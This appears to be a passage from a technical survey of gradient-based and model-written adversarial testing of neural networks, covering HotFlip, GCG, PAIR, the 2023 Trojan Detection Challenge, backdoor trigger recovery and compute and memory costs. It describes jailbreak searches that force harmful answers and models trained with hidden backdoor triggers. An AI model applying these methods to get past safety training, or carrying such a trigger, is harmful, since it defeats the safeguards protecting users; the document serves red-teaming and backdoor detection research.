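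A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, each with a two-number embedding. The input is a single token with embedding (e₁, e₂), and the loss is (e₁ − 1)² + 16e₂².

| Token | Embedding | Loss | Change in loss that the gradient at A predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1 | – |
| B | (3, 0) | 4 | −6 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | 4 | −2 |
| D | (1.6, 0) | 0.36 | −3.2 |

The search starts from A, where the gradient is (−2, 0). Subtracting half the gradient gives the point (1, 0), where the loss is zero, but no token has that embedding. The nearest token is C, with a loss of 4, so rounding makes the result worse than the starting point. The best token is D, which is slightly further from (1, 0) than C is.

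With four tokens, a tester could simply try them all. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens.

### Decoding a changed embedding

In CGDTest, an encoder turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, the search perturbs that list, and a decoder turns the result into a new text. To preserve the grammar and most of the meaning, Nagisetty and colleagues allowed the search to change only named entities, such as the names of people and places.

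The method fails when encoding a sentence and decoding it again changes the text. This sometimes happens, so Nagisetty and colleagues discarded results that had changed too much outside the named entities. The classifier they tested reads the encoding directly, so a perturbed encoding might fool it even though the decoded text, encoded again, would not. Their procedure does not address this problem. Changing a name can also change the correct answer, since whether a tweet is offensive may depend on whom it mentions.

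On the tweet classifier, a specialised tool using particle-swarm search beat CGDTest by 74% to 73%. This kind of search adjusts a population of candidate texts without using gradients. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because later work on large language models has mostly searched over the tokens themselves.

### Ranking substitutions with the gradient

*HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient only to decide which substitutions to try. It takes a text and the model's weights, and returns another text that differs in a few characters or words. The method estimates the effect of replacing token a with token b as

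(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at a. This is how the last column of the table above was worked out: for B, (3, 0) · (−2, 0) = −6.

One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible token substitution at every position. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that without the gradient, each substitution would need its own forward pass. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be about 640,000 passes.

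The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two tokens. In the toy example, the estimate ranks B as the best replacement, but B raises the loss from 1 to 4. If the search runs the model on the two top-ranked tokens, B and D, it chooses D instead. HotFlip also performs poorly when it can make only a few changes. According to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), it found only a few adversarial examples with one or two changes under strict constraints.

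The best-known successor is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe its main loop:

1. Use one backward pass to rank the possible substitutions at every position.
2. Pick a random sample of the highest-ranked ones.
3. Run the model on each of them to measure the actual loss.
4. Make the single substitution with the lowest loss, then start again.

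Most of the computation goes into the third step. The loss is usually the negative log probability of a target output chosen by the tester, but this can be a poor guide to whether the model will produce the target. Suppose the target has three tokens. With one input, the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, and with another it gives each of them 0.6. The loss is lower for the first input, because the product of the probabilities is higher (0.29 against 0.22). But if the model always outputs its most probable token, only the second input is certain to produce the target.

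Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, used a loss that depends mostly on the least probable token, and report that it dramatically improved the search. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100 GPU.

GCG can also reach its target without producing the behaviour the tester is looking for. Judging whether an answer is harmful requires reading many tokens, and the gradient cannot pass back through the choice of each token, so testers often search for inputs that force only a fixed opening. Straznickas and colleagues found that Llama 2, a safety-trained model, often produced the forced opening and then refused. Testers therefore need to check the complete answer before counting a low loss as a counterexample.

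Another complication is that a sequence of tokens may turn into different tokens when a program converts it to text and back. *TROPT* (2026) compares 14 methods for optimising text, including one that filters out such sequences.

### Mixing tokens

A search can assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position, instead of choosing one token. The model then receives the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, which can change smoothly. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, the search has 640,000 numbers to adjust. At the end, it samples actual texts from the probabilities.

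The danger is that a mixture may work when no single token in it does. In the toy example, a mixture of two thirds A and one third B averages to (1, 0), where the loss is zero. But a token drawn from this mixture is either A, with a loss of 1, or B, with a loss of 4, and never D. GBDA, one method of this kind, adds random noise that pushes each mixture towards a single token, and can penalise text that is not fluent.

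PEZ, a related method, stores embeddings instead of probabilities. At every step it rounds them to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded values, and applies it to the unrounded embeddings. The search can therefore adjust when rounding gives a bad result, but its final answer still depends on which tokens are nearest.

According to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), Geisler and colleagues adapted PGD so that the search can also add and remove tokens gradually. The adapted version was about as effective as searching over whole tokens, and more efficient.

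### Perturbations that never become text

A tester can also leave the perturbed embedding as it is, or change values deeper inside the model. Every text is a sequence of embeddings, so this search covers all possible texts and much more. That makes success easier but less informative. The result is evidence of a weakness, but it is not a counterexample because no one could type it as an input.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) uses such a search to detect tampering in an encoder, the part of a search system that turns questions into vectors. It looks for one extra embedding that, placed next to the question, changes the suspect encoder's output a lot and a clean encoder's output only a little. The search takes 120 steps over a sample of 128 questions. The method then compares the resulting vector with the words of real questions and treats a close match as suspicious. It requires a clean encoder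 for comparison, which a tester may not have.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the condition that triggers a known bad behaviour, which might be the model's belief that it is a certain year. They searched for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal values. To interpret the vector, they compared it with features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal values into more understandable parts. The method identified the condition in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

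### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

To measure what a search misses, evaluators need a model with failures they already know about. They can create one by training the model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. This is called a backdoor or trojan, and the misbehaviour is called the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple example, a model trained to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the question starts with the trigger phrase.

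The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in each of two language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of the 100 payloads was a fixed string, such as a harmful computer command, and had ten triggers. Participants received the weights, all the payloads and the triggers for 20 payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers, using at most two days of computing on one A100 or the equivalent.

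Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, and elicitation measured how closely the model's output matched the payload. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and count overlapping sequences of words. Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers, a successor to HotFlip | 0.131 | 0.030 |
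| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, which optimises input and output together | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could elicit nearly every payload, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences resembling the known triggers, which would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. No participant had a recall above 0.17 on either model.

More computing would probably not have helped much, since two GPU-days allow about 10,000 searches at 17 seconds each. The search was difficult mainly because many other inputs elicited the payloads as well as the planted triggers did, or better. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers they already knew, it found a better input for about two thirds of them. A search for the highest probability can therefore move past the planted trigger even after reaching it.

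The low recall matters less for ordinary testing. If the property is "the model never outputs this command", any input that elicits the command is a counterexample, whether or not someone planted it. But high elicitation doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, since a search might force the same string from a clean model. The participants also knew every payload in advance, unlike someone checking an unfamiliar model.

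GCG's elicitation score was 0.068 with the public code and 0.987 with the winning team's version. A search's failure can depend heavily on its settings, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the payloads are hard to reach. Gradients may not have been essential, since Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches could find inputs that forced the payloads.

In a 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size. Maloyan measured the gap only on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so this remains a hypothesis.

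### Trigger recovery since 2023

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest on models that write code, with tens of secret triggers of at most ten tokens each. As before, participants knew the payloads, and the organisers scored both recall and elicitation.

TrojAI, a US government research programme, tested methods for detecting whether a model had a backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), two teams that reconstructed triggers in the language-model round ranked every tampered model above every clean one. Detecting tampering can therefore be much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The report warns that such methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same behaviour.

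The most detailed recent results come from a method that uses no gradients. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) argue that searching the whole vocabulary of a modern language model is computationally infeasible. They rely instead on tampered models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs. It then looks for recurring strings, runs the model on fragments of them, and checks for signs of a backdoor, such as unusually predictable output. Finally, it tests the ten most suspicious fragments.

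The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence when they saw a trigger:

| Model | Parameters | Backdoors detected | Average similarity to the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
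| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two public models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These similarities are far higher than the 2023 recall scores, but the two are not directly comparable because the similarities are based on matching characters rather than word sequences. Each model also had only one trigger, repeated throughout its tampered training examples, rather than a thousand.

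The results also depend on the model outputting what it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the hidden behaviour, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, not the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning are harder to extract than fixed phrases.

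Searches without gradients can be slow too. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an earlier scanner, BAIT, whose running time grows with vocabulary size. It did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model in the table, a Gemma 3 model, probably because the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) limits the work by ranking all single tokens first, then extending only the best ones, one token at a time.

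Other studies also found unintended triggers. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. *Patronus* (2025) found unintended triggers too, although its recall of the planted triggers rose with more search rounds. Low recall therefore results partly from how backdoors work, not only from weak searches.

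### Gradient search against tests written by a model

Another language model can write the test inputs instead. In a method called PAIR, a helper model repeatedly rewrites a request using the tested model's answers. This requires no access to the tested model's weights.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed handwritten templates by the FLOPs they used, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Each method had ten steps to obtain a harmful answer to each of 200 test requests. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of FLOPs, when half the requests had succeeded, and the percentage that had succeeded after ten steps.

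| Tested model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

GCG needed the most computation in every case, and its disadvantage grew with model size. It runs the tested model on 128 candidates at every step, whereas PAIR's helper model stays the same size as the tested model grows. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compared several kinds of search by FLOPs in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, and found that rewriting prompts was more efficient than numerical optimisation.

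There are two reasons to treat the figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues with caution. GCG started from 20 identical placeholder tokens and replaced one token per step, so at least half of the placeholders remained after ten steps. The FLOP totals also look too low. By the study's own formula, the model that judges the answers would use about 30 trillion FLOPs per answer, yet one total in the table is only 8 trillion. Every method calls the judge once per step, so including the judge's compute would reduce GCG's relative disadvantage.

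Running times can also exaggerate the difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 34 seconds for PAIR and 1.8 hours for GCG. But GCG ran with its default settings, and Straznickas and colleagues made their own searches about seven times faster by tuning those settings.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They also counted FLOPs, but gave every model a protective system prompt and rejected inputs with very unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens. Averaged over ten models, GCG succeeded on 24% of requests and PAIR on 13%. A random search that starts from a handwritten template and keeps token changes that lower the loss did best, at 82%. These results support searching directly over tokens, but not the use of gradients.

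The studies differ so much in their models, system prompts and judges that neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. PAIR succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Boreiko and colleagues, but on 79% of requests to Tulu 3 in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues. The two models share the same base but had different safety training.

### Inputs that no user would write

Straznickas and colleagues argue that a language model writes only a limited range of prompts, and that gradient searches can find many others. In the Qwen3 results above, for example, extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only PAIR would have concluded that the training made the model safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the two success rates moved in opposite directions because the training used natural-language prompts, which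 are unlike the token sequences that GCG finds.

Model-written tests also depend on the ability of the model that writes them. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* examined more than 500 pairs of models and found that success drops sharply once the tested model is more capable than the one writing the tests. A gradient search doesn't need another capable model, but each step takes more computation when the tested model is larger.

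GCG often produces gibberish, and a failure that only gibberish can cause may never affect an ordinary user. Boreiko and colleagues found that successful searches relied on pairs of tokens that are rare in real text or absent from it. But the searches succeeded almost as often when adapted to pass the researchers' filter, which accepted 99.9% of ordinary text. The random search's success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and GCG's from 28% to 24%. Text that passes such a filter can still be unnatural. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that texts optimised to look probable to a language model read less fluently than ordinary texts with the same score.

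Model-written tests can also check for behaviour that is hard to express as a target string. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains models to find prompts that lead to behaviour described in plain language, such as making up facts. Another language model checks the results, so the trained models may learn to exploit its mistakes instead of finding real failures.

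The importance of a strange counterexample depends on the property being tested. A meaningless string that makes the model output a harmful command is a real failure if an attacker can choose the input. But a gradient search can't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, so a developer who wants to know that rate has to estimate it by sampling.

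## What a gradient search costs in arithmetic and memory

The arithmetic in each step and the memory that holds the network and its intermediate values limit how long a gradient search can run on a large network. A tester can estimate both in advance from the network's architecture. For language models, the estimates show that the gradient itself accounts for a tiny part of the arithmetic and memory.

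### The cost of one gradient

Most of the arithmetic in a large network is multiplying values by weights. A dense layer multiplies each weight by one input value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs per weight. A language model repeats this for each token, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

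The backward pass involves up to two more products, which *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, counts separately. W denotes the layer's weights, x its input, and g the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

- Multiplying g by W gives the derivatives for the layer's input and costs 2 FLOPs per weight.
- Multiplying g by x gives the derivatives for the weights and costs another 2.

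Training needs both products, so it takes 6 FLOPs per weight and token in total. An input search needs only the product of g and W, so each gradient takes 4 FLOPs per weight and token, the same as two forward passes. For training, Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts half the usual FLOPs for the first layer's backward pass, since no earlier weights need derivatives. This reduction doesn't apply to an input search, because the derivatives must reach the pixels.

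Computing gradients takes similarly little arithmetic for almost any program. For example, a program might multiply four numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. The forward pass computes and stores 6, 24 and 120. The backward pass starts from the last multiplication, 24 × 5, where the derivative for the 5 is 24 and the derivative for the 24 is 5. Multiplying the derivative for the 24 by 4 and by 6 gives derivatives of 20 for the stored 6 and 30 for the input 4. Two more multiplications, 20 × 3 and 20 × 2, give 60 and 40 for the inputs 2 and 3. This takes seven multiplications in total, compared with three for the product alone. With 1,000 numbers, the product and all its derivatives take 2,995 multiplications, whereas computing each derivative separately would take 998,000.

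*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, uses products like this one to illustrate a general theorem. If a program computes a number in T elementary operations, computing the number and all its derivatives takes at most C × T operations, where C doesn't depend on the number of inputs. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), C is always below 6 and usually between 2 and 3. For dense layers, C is 2 for an input gradient and 3 for training.

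### Searching without gradients

A tester who can only run the network can still estimate its gradient by finite differences, running the network once on the original image and once more for each input value, with that value slightly changed. A photograph with 150,528 input values needs 150,529 forward passes. Backpropagation gets the same derivatives with the arithmetic of two forward passes, which is about 75,000 times less.

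A search without gradients doesn't have to estimate every derivative. It can change many pixels at once in a random direction, compare the losses and keep the better image. But each run still returns only one number, which can make the search much slower. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, studied convex functions of d variables, which have no misleading local optima, and assumed a limit on how steep they can be. Gradient methods get within ε of the minimum in about 1/ε² steps, whatever d is. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when ε is at least 1/√d, any method that uses only function values needs about d/ε² evaluations in the worst case, a factor of d more, apart from a logarithmic factor.

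Despite this theorem, gradient-free testing may still work on photographs. A network's loss is not convex, so neither kind of search has such a guarantee, and a tester needs only one counterexample, not the minimum. Square Attack, for instance, beat AutoAttack's three gradient searches on most MNIST networks. The theorem does explain why tools that rely on function values tend to work on networks with few inputs.

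In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das and Mohalik (2021) tested 45 of the ACAS Xu networks, the aircraft collision-avoidance prototypes for which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex. These networks have only five inputs. The search draws random points from the allowed ranges, keeps the best ones, narrows the range of one randomly chosen input to exclude worse points, and repeats within the smaller region. For ten safety properties, it found every violation that the verifiers in the comparison had found, in most cases faster. Because each round narrows only one range, narrowing all of them once takes at least five rounds for these networks and would take at least 150,528 for a photograph with that many input values.

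SobolBox, the 2026 competition entry that stops when more than 21,201 inputs vary, shows that the number of parameters matters much less than the number of inputs. Ladner and colleagues list it as a participant on one set of problems whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and on another with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. No network in the problems it entered had more than 5,376 inputs. The limit of 21,201 comes from SobolBox's sampling formula, not from a calculation of how much computation a search needs. Without that limit, SobolBox would still have the same difficulty with photographs as any other search that uses only function values.

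### A worked example for an image classifier

The number of parameters in a convolutional network is a poor predictor of how much arithmetic it requires. A forward pass through VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, takes about 31 billion FLOPs. Counting 2 FLOPs per parameter would give only about 0.28 billion, because that count ignores that a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The first layer has only 1,728 weights but uses each of them at 50,176 positions. The three fully connected layers contain most of the weights but account for less than 1% of the arithmetic.

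Published operation counts for VGG-16 can mislead by a factor of two. *Model card for vgg16.tv_in1k*, from the timm library of image models, gives 15.5 billion multiply-adds per image. The documentation for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, lists 15.47 "GFLOPS", or billions of operations. The figures agree only because PyTorch counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

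One gradient on VGG-16 therefore costs about 62 billion FLOPs. On VGG-16, the search that the α,β-CROWN team ran on small image transformers, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, would cost:

100 × 1,000 × 62 billion ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, this takes about a minute. *VRAM Estimation*, a set of notes on hardware, lists a peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic of 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for Nvidia's H100 processor and 22.5 × 10¹⁴ for the newer B200. No program sustains peak speed, but a minute per image is realistic on either chip. A processor running at 10¹¹ FLOPs per second would need 17 hours, and would complete fewer than 1,000 steps in the ten minutes per image that Nagisetty and colleagues allowed.

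Computing a single gradient of VGG-16 by finite differences would cost 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about three quarters as much as this entire search.

These figures suggest researchers often run shorter searches than their hardware allows. The study that attacked VGG-16 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images used ten steps from one starting point. CIFAR-10 images have 49 times fewer pixels than the photographs VGG-16 normally receives, so the convolutional layers need correspondingly less arithmetic. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on every image, the attack would have taken about 17 hours at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. The study used the attack only to produce adversarial images, but a tester who wants evidence of robustness has little reason to stop after ten steps.

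### A worked example for a language model

For a language model with 70 billion parameters and an input of 1,000 tokens, computing one gradient takes 4 × 70 billion × 1,000, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, FLOPs. This is more than 4,000 times as many as for VGG-16, but an H100-class chip running at half its peak speed can still do it in less than a second, ignoring memory limits.

The estimate omits the work of comparing each token's values with those of other tokens in a transformer's attention layers, which uses no weights and grows with the square of the input's length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of this work to the rest as T/8D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With D = 8,192, which is typical of a model this size, this work adds 1.5%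 at 1,000 tokens and equals the rest at about 65,000. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for writing code, counts half as much attention work because each token is compared only with those before it. By that count, the two are equal at about 131,000 tokens.

In a search like GCG, most of the arithmetic goes into running the model on the candidate texts. One forward pass requires 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so 512 candidates require 7.2 × 10¹⁶. The gradient makes up only 0.4% of the arithmetic in each step. A search of 500 steps takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

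The table compares this with two open models of 2026 that *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) used to study energy consumption. One is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the model's weights, and only those active parameters count towards the arithmetic. The last column assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, a little under half the H100's peak.

| Model | One gradient (FLOPs) | 512 candidates (FLOPs) | 500 steps (FLOPs) | Chip-hours |
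|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters, 4 billion active | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion, all active | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 |
| 70 billion, all active | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |

A single search takes far less compute than training. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than 100,000 times as many as the search. But running a search for each of 10,000 prompts would take almost a tenth as many FLOPs as training.

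The gradient still saves far more computation than it uses. Without it, trying all 32,000 tokens of a vocabulary at one position in the text would take 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced ARCA, a method that replaces most of this work with an approximation that needs one forward pass, one backward pass and one matrix multiplication.

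A search that adjusts embeddings directly has no candidates to evaluate. Its 500 steps would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than 1% of the GCG total. But it has the rounding problem described in the previous section, so *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) searches over whole tokens to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model.

The tester can also reduce the arithmetic needed for each candidate. In most language models, the values computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the first 960 tokens are fixed and the search changes some of the last 40, the program can compute the values for the fixed part once and reuse them. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 25, from 25 chip-hours to one. Reusing values doesn't help if the search changes tokens at the start of the input.

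Running several candidates together also helps, because the chip then reads the weights from memory once for all of them. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) timed this on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Two texts took about as long as one on an H100, and four took about as long as one on a B200. Beyond that, each additional text added about 0.005 seconds, compared with more than 0.02 seconds for a separate pass. FLOP counts therefore predict running time well only when the chip is busy with arithmetic. Batching saves less for mixtures of experts, because different tokens need different weights. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* measured a method that checks several proposed tokens in one pass. Checking more tokens saved energy on the dense Gemma model when it served one request at a time, but always increased energy use on the two mixtures of experts.

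### Memory

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory. VGG-16's weights take up about 0.55 GB at four bytes each. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at two bytes per weight, which is more than the 80 GB on one H100 but less than the 180 GB on a B200, according to the figures in *VRAM Estimation*. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

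The backward pass also needs values from the forward pass, such as the 6 and the 24 in the multiplication example. For VGG-16, these come to 13.6 million numbers, or 54 MB per image. A batch of 1,000 restarts would need 54 GB, so a tester whose chip has less memory would run the restarts in smaller groups.

An input search needs less memory than training, which also stores a derivative for every weight and, in most methods, running averages. A layer's input x is used only to compute the weight derivatives, so a program that skips them doesn't have to keep x for that purpose. For a ReLU, the backward pass uses only whether the unit was on, which takes one bit to store. In principle, VGG-16's 54 MB could shrink to about 2 MB. Transformers benefit less, because attention multiplies computed values by each other, and the backward pass needs those values. Bound propagation needs more memory, because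 it stores limits on the values as well as the values themselves.

For transformers, the stored values grow with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates them at about 2 × 20 × T × D × L bytes, where L is the number of layers and 20 is a rough count of the stored lists per token and layer. The textbook's example has 64 layers and D = 8,192, which gives about 70 billion parameters. Each token needs 21 MB, so a training batch of 4 million tokens needs 84 TB.

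Checkpointing, also called recomputation or rematerialisation, trades arithmetic for memory. The program stores only some of the values, such as the input to each layer, and repeats parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs the rest. For the 70-billion-parameter model this gives:

| Tokens | Memory if everything is stored | Memory if only each layer's input is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 GB | 1.4 GB |
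| 10,000 | 210 GB | 14 GB |
| 100,000 | 2,100 GB | 140 GB |

The last column includes the values of the one layer that the program is recomputing at the time.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts recomputing activations as one additional forward pass. This raises the arithmetic for training from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. An input gradient takes the equivalent of two without recomputation, so its arithmetic rises by half. But a GCG step would hardly become slower, because the 512 candidates need no backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) proposes recomputing only the attention step, which uses a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic. At 1,000 tokens, this adds only 1% or 2% to the total arithmetic.

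The table assumes that the program never stores the full grid of comparisons between tokens. Each layer has 64 attention heads, each with its own grid, and storing all the grids would take 8 GB at 1,000 tokens and 82 TB at 100,000. FlashAttention, now a standard technique, processes each grid in small blocks and keeps only running totals, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

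If the model still doesn't fit, the tester has to split it across several chips. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists four ways to do this:

- Data parallelism gives each chip a copy of the model and different inputs.
- Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among the chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips.
- Expert parallelism does the same with the experts in a mixture.

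Data parallelism suits testing especially well, because restarts and candidate texts don't depend on each other and the chips rarely have to communicate. But each copy of the model has to fit on its chip. With 1,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 161 GB for its weights and stored values, which fits on one B200. Two H100s have 160 GB in total, so they need checkpointing even with the weights split between them. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least twelve B200s for its weights alone.

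### Where a larger budget does not help

These arithmetic and memory requirements apply only if the tester can differentiate every step from the input to the loss. Many systems contain a step that can't be differentiated, however much computing power is available.

A tester cannot run a backward pass on a closed model because its weights are unavailable. The tester can instead run the gradient search on an open model and try the results on the closed one. This takes only a few extra queries, but it works only if both models share the weakness. The tester can also have a language model criticise each attempt in words and suggest a better one. Developers of such methods often call the criticism a "textual gradient", but *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison. The criticism is not a derivative, and following it is not guaranteed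 to lower the loss.

These methods have mostly been used to improve a system's performance, but the costs should be similar when the goal is to find failures. *AgentGrad* (2026) compared four of them on systems built from several cooperating language models. On a set of questions that require information from several documents, the AgentGrad method used 14.6 million input tokens and 13.4 million output tokens with GPT-5-mini. TextGrad, an earlier method, used 38.6 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens. The paper on textual gradients quotes prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, at which AgentGrad would cost about $245 and TextGrad about $1,016. The experiments in the textual gradients paper cost about $42,500.

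**Sampled text.** No gradient passes back through the model's choice of each token, which is why GCG uses a fixed target text. To test for a quality of the whole answer, the usual substitute is to sample many answers, score each one, and compute a gradient showing how the input affects its probability. The score-weighted average of these gradients points towards inputs that make high-scoring answers more likely. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 100 answers of 500 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per step, not much less than scoring 512 candidates. The estimate is also noisy, and it is little help if none of the sampled answers shows the failure.

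**Hard routing.** In a mixture of experts, a small component picks the experts for each token. The gradient passes through only the chosen experts, so it doesn't show what the others would have done. A small change to the input can change which experts are chosen and make the output jump. The tester could run every expert and blend the results, which would take about 6.5 times as much arithmetic for the Gemma mixture in the table. But the blended model is a different network, so the tester would still have to check any counterexample on the original. For token searches, keeping the ordinary gradient as a rough guide is simpler, since the forward passes on the candidates already include the real routing.

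**Quantised arithmetic.** Developers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits to save memory. A search can still compute the input gradient, because the weights stay fixed. But if the network also rounds the values it computes, the gradient is all zeros and the search fails, which can be mistaken for evidence of robustness. The usual workaround is to round in the forward pass and ignore the rounding in the backward pass. This adds almost no arithmetic but gives only an approximate gradient.

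**Tool calls.** A model may send a query to a search engine or run a program, then continue with the result. Backpropagation needs a record of every operation, and the tester rarely has one for an outside program. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* notes that the results of simulations and physical measurements are usually inexact, and that greater accuracy takes more resources. The tester then has to minimise the total resources used across all runs, which may favour many rough runs over a few precise ones. If the tool's answer doesn't depend much on the input being searched over, the tester can use less computation by treating the answer as fixed text and differentiating only the model's part.

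**Long agent runs.** An agent's run combines sampled text with tool calls over many steps. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model produces a record of 100,000 tokens. If the record is held fixed, one gradient through it takes between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, depending on how attention is counted, and checkpointing adds another 50%. The lower figure is less than a single GCG step on a short prompt.

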